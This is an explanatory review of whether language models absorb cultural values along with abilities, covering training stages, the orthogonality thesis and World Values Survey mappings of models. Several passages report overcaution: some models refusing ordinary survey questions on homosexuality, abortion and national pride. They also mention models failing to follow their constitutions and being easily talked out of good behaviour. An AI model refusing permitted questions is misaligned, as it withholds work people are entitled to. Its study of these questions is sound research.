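# Whether language models take on cultural values along with their abilities

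## The claim that values come with ability, and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model learns from an enormous body of text, rather than from facts and opinions typed in by hand. People wrote that text or the material it was derived from, and they had views on family, religion, guns, the state and what one owes to strangers. The question is whether a model can learn skills from the text without also picking up those views.

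Some writers think language models can't gain abilities without also taking on values. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that these models are intelligent because they have absorbed human values along with human knowledge. But "values come with ability" can mean several things, and a result that refutes one version of the claim may not refute the others.

*Capability* is how well a model performs tasks that have a checkable standard, such as mathematics, coding or factual questions. A model's *value profile* is the pattern of its answers to questions about what is good, right or important. Researchers often measure it with the surveys that sociologists give to people. A *default answer* is the answer a model gives when nobody has told it whose view to give. All three terms describe a model's outputs, without implying that the model believes anything.

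### How developers build a model, and where values can get in

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the correct token slightly more likely. This is repeated trillions of times. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, for example, describes pretraining on web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, with 15.1 trillion tokens for the flagship model and about 22 trillion for the smaller ones. Most of a model's knowledge and general language ability comes from this stage, which produces what is called a base model.

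A model can pick up values in training because the procedure does not treat them separately. A model that learns to predict a newspaper's editorials has to predict the editorial line as well as the grammar. But a base model has no single viewpoint of its own. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, describe it as a "mixture of personas" that can continue a text in the manner of any author it learned from.

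Other models generated about 10 trillion of the tokens in the *K2-Horizon* data. Older discussions of "human text" overlook this kind of synthetic data. Any values in it come indirectly, through the models that wrote it and the people who wrote the instructions.

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining, which continues the prediction training on a smaller, more selective set of data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes runs of 280 and 500 billion tokens meant to prepare models for work as agents. Developers can also use midtraining to instill values deliberately. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested a model that had learned compassion for animals during midtraining, and found that later training in helpfulness weakened the compassion significantly, while later training in coding left it intact. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one model of 8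 billion parameters and one set of texts, but it suggests that whether a value survives depends on the training that follows.

Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Whoever writes those answers determines what counts as a good answer, and other models now write most of them.

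The next stage is preference optimisation. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the classic version, in which human annotators rank several answers to the same prompt and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons.

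Either way, training puts the annotators' judgements into the model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that developers use annotators where a standard is easy to recognise but hard to write down, which is true of most values. Training also puts in the company's own position, through its instructions to annotators and through documents such as the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) covers both routes and warns that models commonly fail to follow their constitutions.

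*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models carry over value biases from their base models. More preference data narrowed the differences between reward models, but the paper still concludes that a developer who picks a base model for its performance is also picking values.

A developer can also get a capable model through distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's answers. This is usually much cheaper than building the same ability from scratch. The student could pick up the teacher's values from those answers, possibly even when the answers never mention them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports this happening with a fondness for a particular animal.

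### Knowing a value and expressing it

When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers orange. When asked what colour pumpkins are in Japan, it answers green, which is correct for most Japanese pumpkins. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish what a model can produce from what it produces unprompted. GPT-4o had already learned the Japanese fact, but didn't give it until the question named the country.

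They then measured the gap in seven models, using questions about names, cities and customs in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali settings. The gap is the probability of the locally correct answer when an English question follows a line such as "I live in Turkey", minus the probability of that answer when the question is in Turkish and no country appears. It was usually above 10% and reached 68% for one small model in Bengali. The gap was smaller in bigger models, at 22% for the larger size of Google's Gemma 2 and 35% for the smaller, and 20% and 37% for the larger and smaller sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Putting a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, in front of the question closed much of the gap.

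The question about pumpkins is factual, as are most questions about names and cities, but the same split can occur with values. A model might describe quite accurately how a typical Egyptian respondent answers a question about divorce, yet give an answer closer to the typical Dutch one when the prompt doesn't mention Egypt. In the terms used here, it knows the Egyptian value and expresses the Dutch one.

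Even when the prompt names a value, a model can recognise the action that fits it but fail to choose that action when answering as someone who holds the value. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested models on 15,000 questions under two conditions. In one, the model had to pick the action that fits a stated value; in the other, it had to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Accuracy was lower in the second condition. The drops were small (the largest average was 3.9%, for Gemini), but they reached 10% when the researchers counted only questions where the model had already recognised the right action.

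A test of cultural knowledge and a survey of default answers measure different things. A model can get much better at the test without changing its answers to the survey.

### The argument that the two cannot come apart

Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, defines values broadly as "systematic preferences", or criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. By this definition, moral values are one kind among many.

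He argues, roughly, that language models learn by predicting human text, which writers have already filtered because they want to be both right and acceptable to their readers. Plans for murder or embezzlement rarely appear in public documents, and where they do, the document usually condemns them. Correctness and acceptability are both patterns that help with prediction, so the model learns both in the same way. In his example, a model will continue "Killing innocent people is" with "evil" or "morally wrong", and practically never with "OK", for the same kind of reason that it continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". He concludes that answers tend to be both factually correct and normatively good, and that knowledge and values are not independent in systems of this kind.

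The argument is weakest where it relies on the text being acceptable, because readers in Riyadh and readers in Amsterdam accept different things. Even if the argument works, the model ends up with the values of whoever wrote most of the text. The web also contains plenty that few readers anywhere would defend. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that pretrained models tend to reproduce harmful and biased speech along with everything else. The claim that models give ethical answers by default fits a finished assistant much better than it fits a base model.

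The step about learning is sounder, at least for pretraining. But just as someone who learned French and Catholicism from the same teachers can lose one and keep the other, a model's values and abilities might still be separable after it learns them together.

Heylighen also makes a more ambitious argument, that a mind without values could not tell what is relevant and would be overwhelmed by possibilities. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is one of 10^2000 possible answers. No computer can work through that many options. An agent that had to examine everything before deciding what matters would never act, which philosophers and AI researchers call the frame problem. Living things avoid it because their values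 direct their attention towards food and danger and away from most other things. Heylighen argues that language models avoid it because human text has taught them which next steps people would find relevant.

This is why he dismisses the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He says that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory will never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step.

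The relevance argument depends heavily on the broad definition of values. A search needs some way to rank the next steps, but a chess program can rank positions well without having any moral values. The argument is therefore a good reason to think that a capable system needs preferences of some kind, but a much weaker reason to think that these must be moral preferences or those of any particular culture.

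### What the orthogonality thesis does and doesn't rule out

Heylighen directs this argument against the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in theory have almost any ultimate aim. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows for some exceptions. A system with very low intelligence might be unable to hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

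The orthogonality thesis is about what could exist, so evidence about what usually happens can't refute it. Even if every language model ever trained shared its authors' values, a clever agent with alien goals would still be possible. Bostrom is explicit that he means logical possibility and not ease of construction. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. The argument doesn't show that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among the machines people actually build, though many people hear "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated".

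Bostrom even lists inheritance as one way to predict what a superintelligence would want. A digital mind copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model isn't copied from a brain, but it learns from human writing, so a weaker form of the same reasoning seems to apply.

Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* argues that language models inherit human values along with their abilities. It accepts the orthogonality thesis in the abstract but calls it misleading for models trained on human text. It claims that pretraining fills a model with human norms and post-training selects among them. It names two findings that would count against this view: that base models behave no more like humans under some prompts than under others, and that post-training works just as well on an agent never trained on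 human-made data. The essay also raises the good objection that a model can represent a norm without being bound by it, just as an actor who plays saints and villains equally well is not necessarily a saint.

The remaining disagreement is whether a single fixed goal could guide a flexible intelligence through an open world. If Heylighen is right that it couldn't, then parts of Bostrom's graph are empty, and the thesis is false as a claim about physically possible agents. Experiments on today's language models can settle what happens to values in those models, but not whether Heylighen is right.

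### Abilities first, values later

Aydin and colleagues see the order of the same training stages as an accident. Developers build capabilities first and add values second, which "simply reflects the historical course of development". Early models were so limited that the pressing need was to make them more powerful. Once they were, a wider community noticed that their values mattered, and developers added further training to their existing procedure. Aydin and colleagues compare the result to lipstick on a pig, because users can rather easily talk even the most celebrated models out of their good behaviour.

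Their alternative, model raising, is to rewrite the training text so that values are present from the first token. The model would read *Moby Dick* framed as a first-person account of someone reading it today. It would read about scientific fraud together with the harm the fraud caused, and about kindness in a scripted conversation with a grandfather. Simple material would come before hard moral dilemmas. An existing model would rewrite the text, passing on its knowledge and values together. They hope this would make skills and values much harder to separate.

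That hope only makes sense if values and abilities separate fairly easily now. Yet Aydin and colleagues also hold that pretraining already gives a model an initial alignment to whatever values are implicit in the text. So they accept that a model picks up values by default, but deny that those values last. They ran no experiment, and they offer the proposal as an idea to consider.

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, take the historical point further. They propose writing selected values as explicit, prioritized rules that a program can check. Two institutions could then run the same reasoning engine with different priorities. Their demonstration is a short C program, much simpler than a language model, but it shows what a clean separation of values from ability would look like.

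### An early case: GPT-3's American accent

In 2021, Johnson, Panai and colleagues ran an early test of the idea that models inherit a culture, using OpenAI's GPT-3 before the company had added much post-training. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), they had the model summarise texts from several countries whose values clashed with majority opinion in the United States. English made up 93% of GPT-3's training data. The team proposed that values pass from people to training data, then to the model and its output.

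The later journal version, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), reports how many of the model's summaries kept the values of the original texts. The model summarised an Australian firearms law, which puts public safety above gun ownership, six times. Four summaries kept that value reasonably well, one blamed the Greens party, and one warned of confiscation and urged readers to lobby against the bill. Three of nine summaries kept the point of a passage in which Simone de Beauvoir mocks men who want a woman to resist before she submits, and one turned it into dating advice about how women like dangerous men. Six of twenty summaries of Angela Merkel's 2015 defence of taking in refugees were faithful. The values in United Nations and UNESCO texts were better preserved.

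These examples are striking, but they are weak evidence. The researchers chose texts that they expected to clash with the model's values, judged the summaries themselves, and compare their method to beachcombing. OpenAI kept changing the model while they worked. GPT-3 was also an unreliable summariser that produced nonsense in several of the Merkel runs, so it is hard to tell a shifted value from a botched summary. Bad advice about dangerous men is also not unique to the United States. The study matters mostly as history, because it examined the question early and on a nearly raw model.

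### Four readings, and what would count against each

*Strict inseparability*, the strongest reading, is the claim that no capable language model could lack the values of its training text. One capable model whose values clearly differ from those of its training text would refute it. The difference has to appear in the model's default answers, because playing a part on request shows only that the model knows the values that go with the part.

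*Default inheritance* is the more modest claim that a model takes on the values of its training text unless someone intervenes. A single exception does not undermine this reading. Evidence against it could come from training similar models on bodies of text with plainly different values, leaving them otherwise unchanged, and finding that they give the same default answers. It would also count against the reading if default answers depended more on the wording of the question than on the training text.

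*Entanglement in the weights* holds that nobody can change an existing model's values without changing its capability. A before-and-after test would count against this claim if the model's value profile changed a lot while its scores for mathematics, coding and factual questions stayed the same. A fall in those scores wouldn't prove the claim, because clumsy training can damage a model whatever the subject. A fair test would compare the fall with the effect of the same amount of training on neutral material.

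*Transfer by copying* is the claim that distilling a model's capability into a student model also copies its values. A student that matched its teacher on capability tests but kept a different value profile would count against this claim. The student's values before distillation matter a great deal, because teacher and student have often learned from much the same web text and may already have agreed about divorce, for example.

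## Placing models on a map of national values

If models inherit values by default, their default answers should lean towards the views of the people who wrote most of their training text. To check this, researchers need to know what people in different countries think. Sociologists have been asking them since 1981 through the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers topics such as religion, family, politics and trust, and has reached about 120 countries and territories.

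Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, made an early attempt to ask language models such questions. The three multilingual models they tested (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R) could fill in a missing word but couldn't hold a conversation. So they turned each question into a sentence with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ...", and compared the model's probabilities for "important" and "unimportant". They used over 200 questions from the WVS and 24 from a survey by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They machine-translated the questions into 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country or region.

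The answers varied with the language. On the WVS questions, between 42% and 51% of country pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. But the models' scores had no statistically significant correlation with the countries' real scores for any WVS category or any of Hofstede's dimensions. With only 13 countries, a weak relation could easily have gone unnoticed. The models' scores didn't match each other well either. Although mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia, their scores for individualism had a correlation of −0.14.

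Arora and colleagues suggest that the few people who edit Wikipedia in a language are not typical of the country where it is spoken. If so, default inheritance could still be true, because the models could have the editors' values, but the study had no data on those values.

### Ten questions and two axes

The best-known method for chatbots uses only ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey (IVS), which merges the WVS with the European Values Study. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel chose these questions to draw a map on which each country is a point.

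The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. A respondent's position on it depends mostly on five questions: how important God is in their life, whether abortion is justifiable, how proud they are of their nationality, whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and which qualities children should learn at home. The answers to the last question form an "autonomy index", which sets independence and determination against obedience and religious faith.

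The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. The other five questions ask how happy the respondent is, whether most people can be trusted, whether the respondent has signed a petition, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and which goals the country should put first: keeping order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices or protecting free speech. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) associates survival values with economic and physical security, conformity and distrust, and self-expression values with autonomy, tolerance, quality of life and political participation. Countries close together on the map have similar values, but being further to the right isn't a better score.

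Some of these questions are a poor fit for a language model, which has no nationality to be proud of and has never had the chance to sign a petition. *Measuring the Machine* notes that some WVS questions are more about people's experience than their values, which is a bigger problem when the respondent isn't a person.

### From ten answers to one point

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used these questions to place OpenAI's GPT models on the map. They first rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses in 112 countries and territories. They excluded five countries where at least one question had no valid answers, leaving 107.

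The calculation starts by standardising each answer, so that a ten-point scale and a four-point scale count equally:

z = (answer − average answer) / standard deviation

Next comes principal component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of the answers that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. Tao and colleagues kept the first two sums and rotated them so that each question would count mainly towards one. The first, PC1, corresponds to survival versus self-expression, and the second, PC2, to traditional versus secular-rational. The last step rescales both to match the published map:

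x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A person who gave the average answer to all ten questions would be at (0.38, −0.01) on the map. Each extra unit of PC1 moves a person 1.81 to the right. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions within each survey year, then averaged across years.

A model's answers go through the same calculation, using the averages, standard deviations and weights from the human data. The prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", and nine variants replaced "average human being" with phrases like "typical person" or "world citizen". The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and averaged the resulting positions. Cultural distance is the straight-line distance between the model's average position and a country's position.

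The map's two components capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two models at the same point on it could still answer several questions differently.

A country's point also averages the answers of people who disagree, while a model may give the same answer every time. If a model always rates homosexuality 10 out of 10, it is plotted like a country where everyone does. A model could well land somewhere no country is as a result.

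### Five GPT models, 2020 to 2024

The study tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced all of them, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but most later work uses those results as a starting point.

When the prompt named no country, all five models leaned towards self-expression and resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was nearest to Sweden, at 0.24, and farther from Jordan than GPT-4o was, at 5.14. GPT-4 was not very close to any country, with Australia the nearest at 0.86. When told to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, GPT-4o came within 0.36 of that country, so ignorance doesn't explain the gap between them.

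The models agreed much less on the vertical axis and showed no trend over time. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-4-turbo as more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 as close to the world average. The label for GPT-4-turbo is a bit odd, because its nearest neighbours were the Netherlands, Switzerland and Iceland. GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 from the Netherlands and GPT-4o was 0.45 from it, so the two models were at most 0.66 apart.

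Tao and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the English prompts, skewed training text, and the values of a US-based development team. They suspect that human feedback made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular, but they call their account of the later models speculative because OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained them.

### Twelve models, ten of them on the map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with models from more countries. They asked twelve models the same ten questions and calibrated the map on 88 countries with complete data. These are the positions under a neutral prompt, averaged over ten wordings:

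| Model | Made in | x (self-expression) | y (secular-rational) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Llama3.1-8B | United States | none | none |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
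| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | none | none |

Every model with a position is in the self-expression half, including all four Chinese ones. The average of the ten, (2.97, 0.59), is also close to the reference point of (3.35, 0.50) that Nguyen and Ahmad take from Tao and colleagues. (They call this point the GPT average in one place and GPT-4o in another.)

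But the models vary widely around this average. They range from −1.72 to 3.96 on the vertical axis, so they have no common position between traditional and secular values. Even among the three Qwen models, which come from one company and one model generation, the 3B and 7B versions are 4.56 units apart on this axis. GPT-4o-mini is far to the right and well into the traditional half, a different position from Finland's. "Western" is therefore too specific a name for what these models share, which is little more than a lean towards self-expression.

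Distances in the two studies aren't comparable, because Tao and colleagues ran their component analysis on individual people, while Nguyen and Ahmad ran theirs on country averages and then applied the same rescaling formula. Country averages differ less than individuals do, so dividing by their standard deviation stretches the scale and can place the same answer further out. This may partly explain a value like 6.05. The positions also shift with the prompt, and changing only its tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units.

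Two models have no position on the map because they refused too many questions. Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride. These questions are among those that divide countries most. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that safety training can make a model unmeasurable on the topics the map depends on. The finding about "every model" therefore covers only those that answered enough questions to be placed.

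AceGPT would have been the most interesting case, since a model trained on Arabic text should move towards Arab countries if the text determines its position. But one of its ten answers was missing. To see where the model might fall, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the middle of the scale. This put it near (0.5, 1.5), with neighbours in East Asia and Eastern Europe and no Arab country nearby. They rightly don't treat this as a valid position, because they made up one of the answers. AceGPT's developers also added the Arabic text after the original pretraining, so the model isn't a clean test of what a model learns from Arabic text alone.

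### Why they might all lean the same way

One explanation for default inheritance is that the models learned from much the same English web text. This could apply to Chinese models too. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a model trained on a huge amount of Chinese text shares so much global web and technical material with its American rivals that this material dilutes the influence of the Chinese text.

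Similar post-training would produce the same pattern. If developers everywhere reward answers that sound tolerant, helpful and respectful of personal choice, their models will move to the right of the map whatever text they were pretrained on. GPT-3 already leaned towards self-expression before OpenAI added the human-feedback training it used for GPT-3.5-turbo, which is weak evidence that post-training doesn't explain the whole pattern. But the version Tao and colleagues tested wasn't a raw base model, so this evidence is inconclusive.

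Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, favour post-training as the cause. They argue that the web is so large and diverse that developers are unlikely to have manipulated their pretraining data substantially. This argument misses the simplest version of inheritance, which needs no manipulation. A developer who collects whatever text is available will get more from some countries than from others.

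Synthetic training data could also spread one model's values to many others. Hu and colleagues list this among the factors that could pull models towards a common average, but they compared models at only one point in time and describe the convergence as a theoretical inference.

Nguyen and Ahmad asked every survey question in English, even of the Chinese and Arabic models. They conclude that the Western lean comes more from the survey, which reduces ten English questions to two dimensions, than from the training data. This goes further than their evidence, because they didn't try another language or another set of questions. Their failure to place one model is also weak evidence about why the others are where they are.

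Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) changed the questions in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Under the direct survey, all three sat in the upper right of the map. This was partly an artefact, because 40% of Qwen's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10 and Llama refused up to 30% of questions. So the researchers replaced the ratings with everyday dilemmas. Instead of asking how important religion is, they asked whether the model would support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They then measured the probability the model gave each of the two options, so it could not refuse or choose a midpoint.

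The points moved further towards secular and self-expression values, so the wording clearly matters. If the lean came only from evasive answers to blunt questions, it should have shrunk. The dilemmas also have a weakness, since another model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) drafted them, in English. Checks involving people were fairly reassuring. Two people and a Claude model reviewed 300 test scenarios for relevance, neutrality and realism, and 296 passed. When 65 Vietnamese respondents answered both the survey questions and the matching dilemmas, the two sets of answers were significantly related for six of the ten topics.

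### GPT-4 against ERNIE

Comparing a Chinese model with an American one might show whether a model's values come from its training text. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu. They wrote 200 prompts, half about individualism and half about power distance, which is Hofstede's term for how far people accept unequal power. In one prompt, a software engineer can either lead a project that would greatly advance her career or help her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to protect most of her time for her own project, while ERNIE told her to put the team first.

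Fenech-Borg and colleagues scored GPT-4 and ERNIE on a scale from −2 to +2. GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for power distance, while ERNIE scored −0.89 for individualism and 0.76 for power distance. On an index of fit with Hofstede's national scores for individualism, GPT-4 reached 0.91 for the United States and ERNIE 0.85 for China. The researchers conclude that models inherit a "cultural gene" from their training text.

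These differences are large, but the study is shaky. The researchers gave each prompt to each model only once, with some randomness switched on. The methods section lists ERNIE "or" Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen as examples of the Chinese model, although the abstract and results name ERNIE. The paper also prints its main table and part of its literature review twice.

Other comparisons of the same two model families conflict with that result. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) put WVS questions to GPT-4 and to a version of ERNIE trained on both Chinese and English. When ERNIE answered in Chinese, its distance was 0.24 from Chinese respondents and 0.11 from English-speaking ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.34 and 0.04. ERNIE was closer than GPT-4 to the Chinese respondents, but it was still closer to the English speakers than to the Chinese.

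Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 psychological tasks on which East Asians and North Americans tend to differ, with 100 runs for each combination of model and prompt language. In one task, the model sees three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, and picks the two that belong together. East Asians more often choose the seagull and the sky, which go together in a scene, while Americans more often choose the two animals. GPT-4o, an American model, made the East Asian choice more often than ERNIE, a Chinese one. ERNIE rated excitement higher as an ideal feeling, which is the American pattern. These tasks measure habits of thought and feeling more than values, but the results count against the idea that a model carries the culture of the country where it was made.

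GPT-4's answers don't always place it closest to the United States. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, 50 times each, and compared the results with six countries. Five models were nearest to the United States, including both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4 was nearest to Iran, and was the only model that fit China even loosely. Training text seems unlikely to explain GPT-4's closeness to Iran, and the questionnaire is a more likely cause. The study found that a model's country of origin was a poor guide to its results. Luther and Brown conclude that models reflect their training data instead, but they didn't measure any model's training data.

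Adding more models helps a little. Negru and colleagues tested two models from each country on statements from an online debating site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". As groups, the American and Chinese models differed in the same directions as American and Chinese people do. However, that comparison included only the statements on which the two groups disagreed and stretched the scores to fill the whole scale, which makes any difference look bigger. Individually, Alibaba's Qwen fitted the Chinese profile, while DeepSeek was often closer to the American models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compares models with people on the WVS and a questionnaire about moral foundations, reports that US values persist in Chinese models.

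A bigger study does find regional differences, though on politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and scored how favourable the descriptions were. The results varied with the region a model came from and the language of the prompt. Chinese models made for an international audience also differed from those made for the domestic market. This suggests that the intended customers matter as well as the country, though the two kinds of model may also have learned from different text.

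Even careful testing of GPT-4 and ERNIE can't isolate the effect of training text, because the models also differ in the company that made them, the people who rated their answers, the customers they serve and the laws that govern them. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* notes that the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values. ERNIE's advice to put the team first could come from millions of Chinese web pages, or from example answers that someone at Baidu wrote with the regulator in mind.

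## How much of a survey result is noise

Anyone who places a model on the map assumes it would give much the same answers to slightly reworded questions. Psychologists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. A scale whose readings vary by twenty kilograms is no use for weighing anyone, so it makes sense to check reliability first. But even if the answers are reliable, the ten survey questions may not measure anything like a culture when a language model answers them.

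### Small changes to the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind most value surveys of models: that answers stay the same after trivial changes to the question (stability), that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others (extrapolation), and that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country (steerability). They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all leading models at the time.

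One study tested stability with 180 questions from a collection of World Values Survey and Pew Research items that people in 15 countries had answered. It reversed the order of the options or had the model reply with a number instead of words. Neither change should affect the answers, but they often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

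They also tried a less direct test. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated which applicant they preferred. The test used 600 pairs of letters, 100 for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 0.02 on power distance. This is weaker evidence of instability than the results from reversing the options, because having to explain a choice is a fairly good reason to change it.

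To test extrapolation, Khan and colleagues had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 13 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions gave the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so drawing conclusions from a few dimensions is a problem whether people or models answer the questions.

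The models failed more clearly on steerability. When they answered the 180 questions as people from particular countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. These results seem to contradict Tao and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o came close to Jordan on their map when told to answer as a Jordanian. But the map reduces ten answers to two numbers, so errors on separate questions can cancel out. Comparing the models with national figures is also a bit harsh, since a single real Jordanian's answers would probably be far from those figures too.

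Whether a question has a neutral option can matter even more. Mazeika and colleagues used questions that forced GPT-4o to choose, and reported that it values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also got unequal values when they offered four options with no midpoint. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. They conclude that the ranking came largely from the format. But the neutral answer isn't obviously the truer one, because a model trained to sound fair would choose it even if its advice favoured some lives over others in practice.

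### Comparing the noise with the differences between models

Unstable answers can still be useful if the differences between models are large enough. To check this, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. σ_seed comes from asking the question ten times in identical words and changing only the random seed, the number that sets the model's random choices. σ_prompt comes from 30 versions of the instruction before the question: ten descriptions of the respondent, each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. σ_culture, the bottom term, is the spread of the models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means that chance and wording, added together, move one model's answer by more than the models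 typically differ.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question (42%), and above 2 for 14 of them. The highest ratio was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. Larger models weren't always steadier. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, while GPT-4o-mini failed on two.

How bad this is depends partly on the formula. Suppose that σ_seed is 0.3, σ_prompt is 0.9 and σ_culture is 1.0. The ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2, so the question fails. But independent sources of noise partly cancel, so the usual way to combine them is the square root of the sum of their squares:

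√(0.3² + 0.9²) / 1.0 = √0.90 ≈ 0.95

The question now passes. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this alternative and call their sum a conservative upper bound. It is conservative for someone deciding whether to trust a measurement, but it also raises the number of failures. Simple addition can overstate the combined noise by at most a factor of √2 (about 1.41), so the 14 pairs above 2 would fail either way, while some of the other 35 might pass.

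The denominator is a bigger problem, because it measures how much the models disagree. If all of them give nearly the same answer to a question, σ_culture might be only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A model with a σ_seed of 0.05 and a σ_prompt of 0.1 then scores 1.5 and fails, even though its answers barely change. Adding one model with unusual answers to the group would improve every other model's score. This matters for default inheritance, which predicts that models trained on much the same web text will agree, because the more they agree, the worse they score. The spread between countries is a better denominator for deciding which country a model resembles, and Khan and colleagues used it for their survey questions.

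A question can also score well overall even when one model's answers to it are unstable. The question on homosexuality had a median ratio of just 0.57, partly because four models answered 10 out of 10 every time. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under 25 of 29 alternative wordings.

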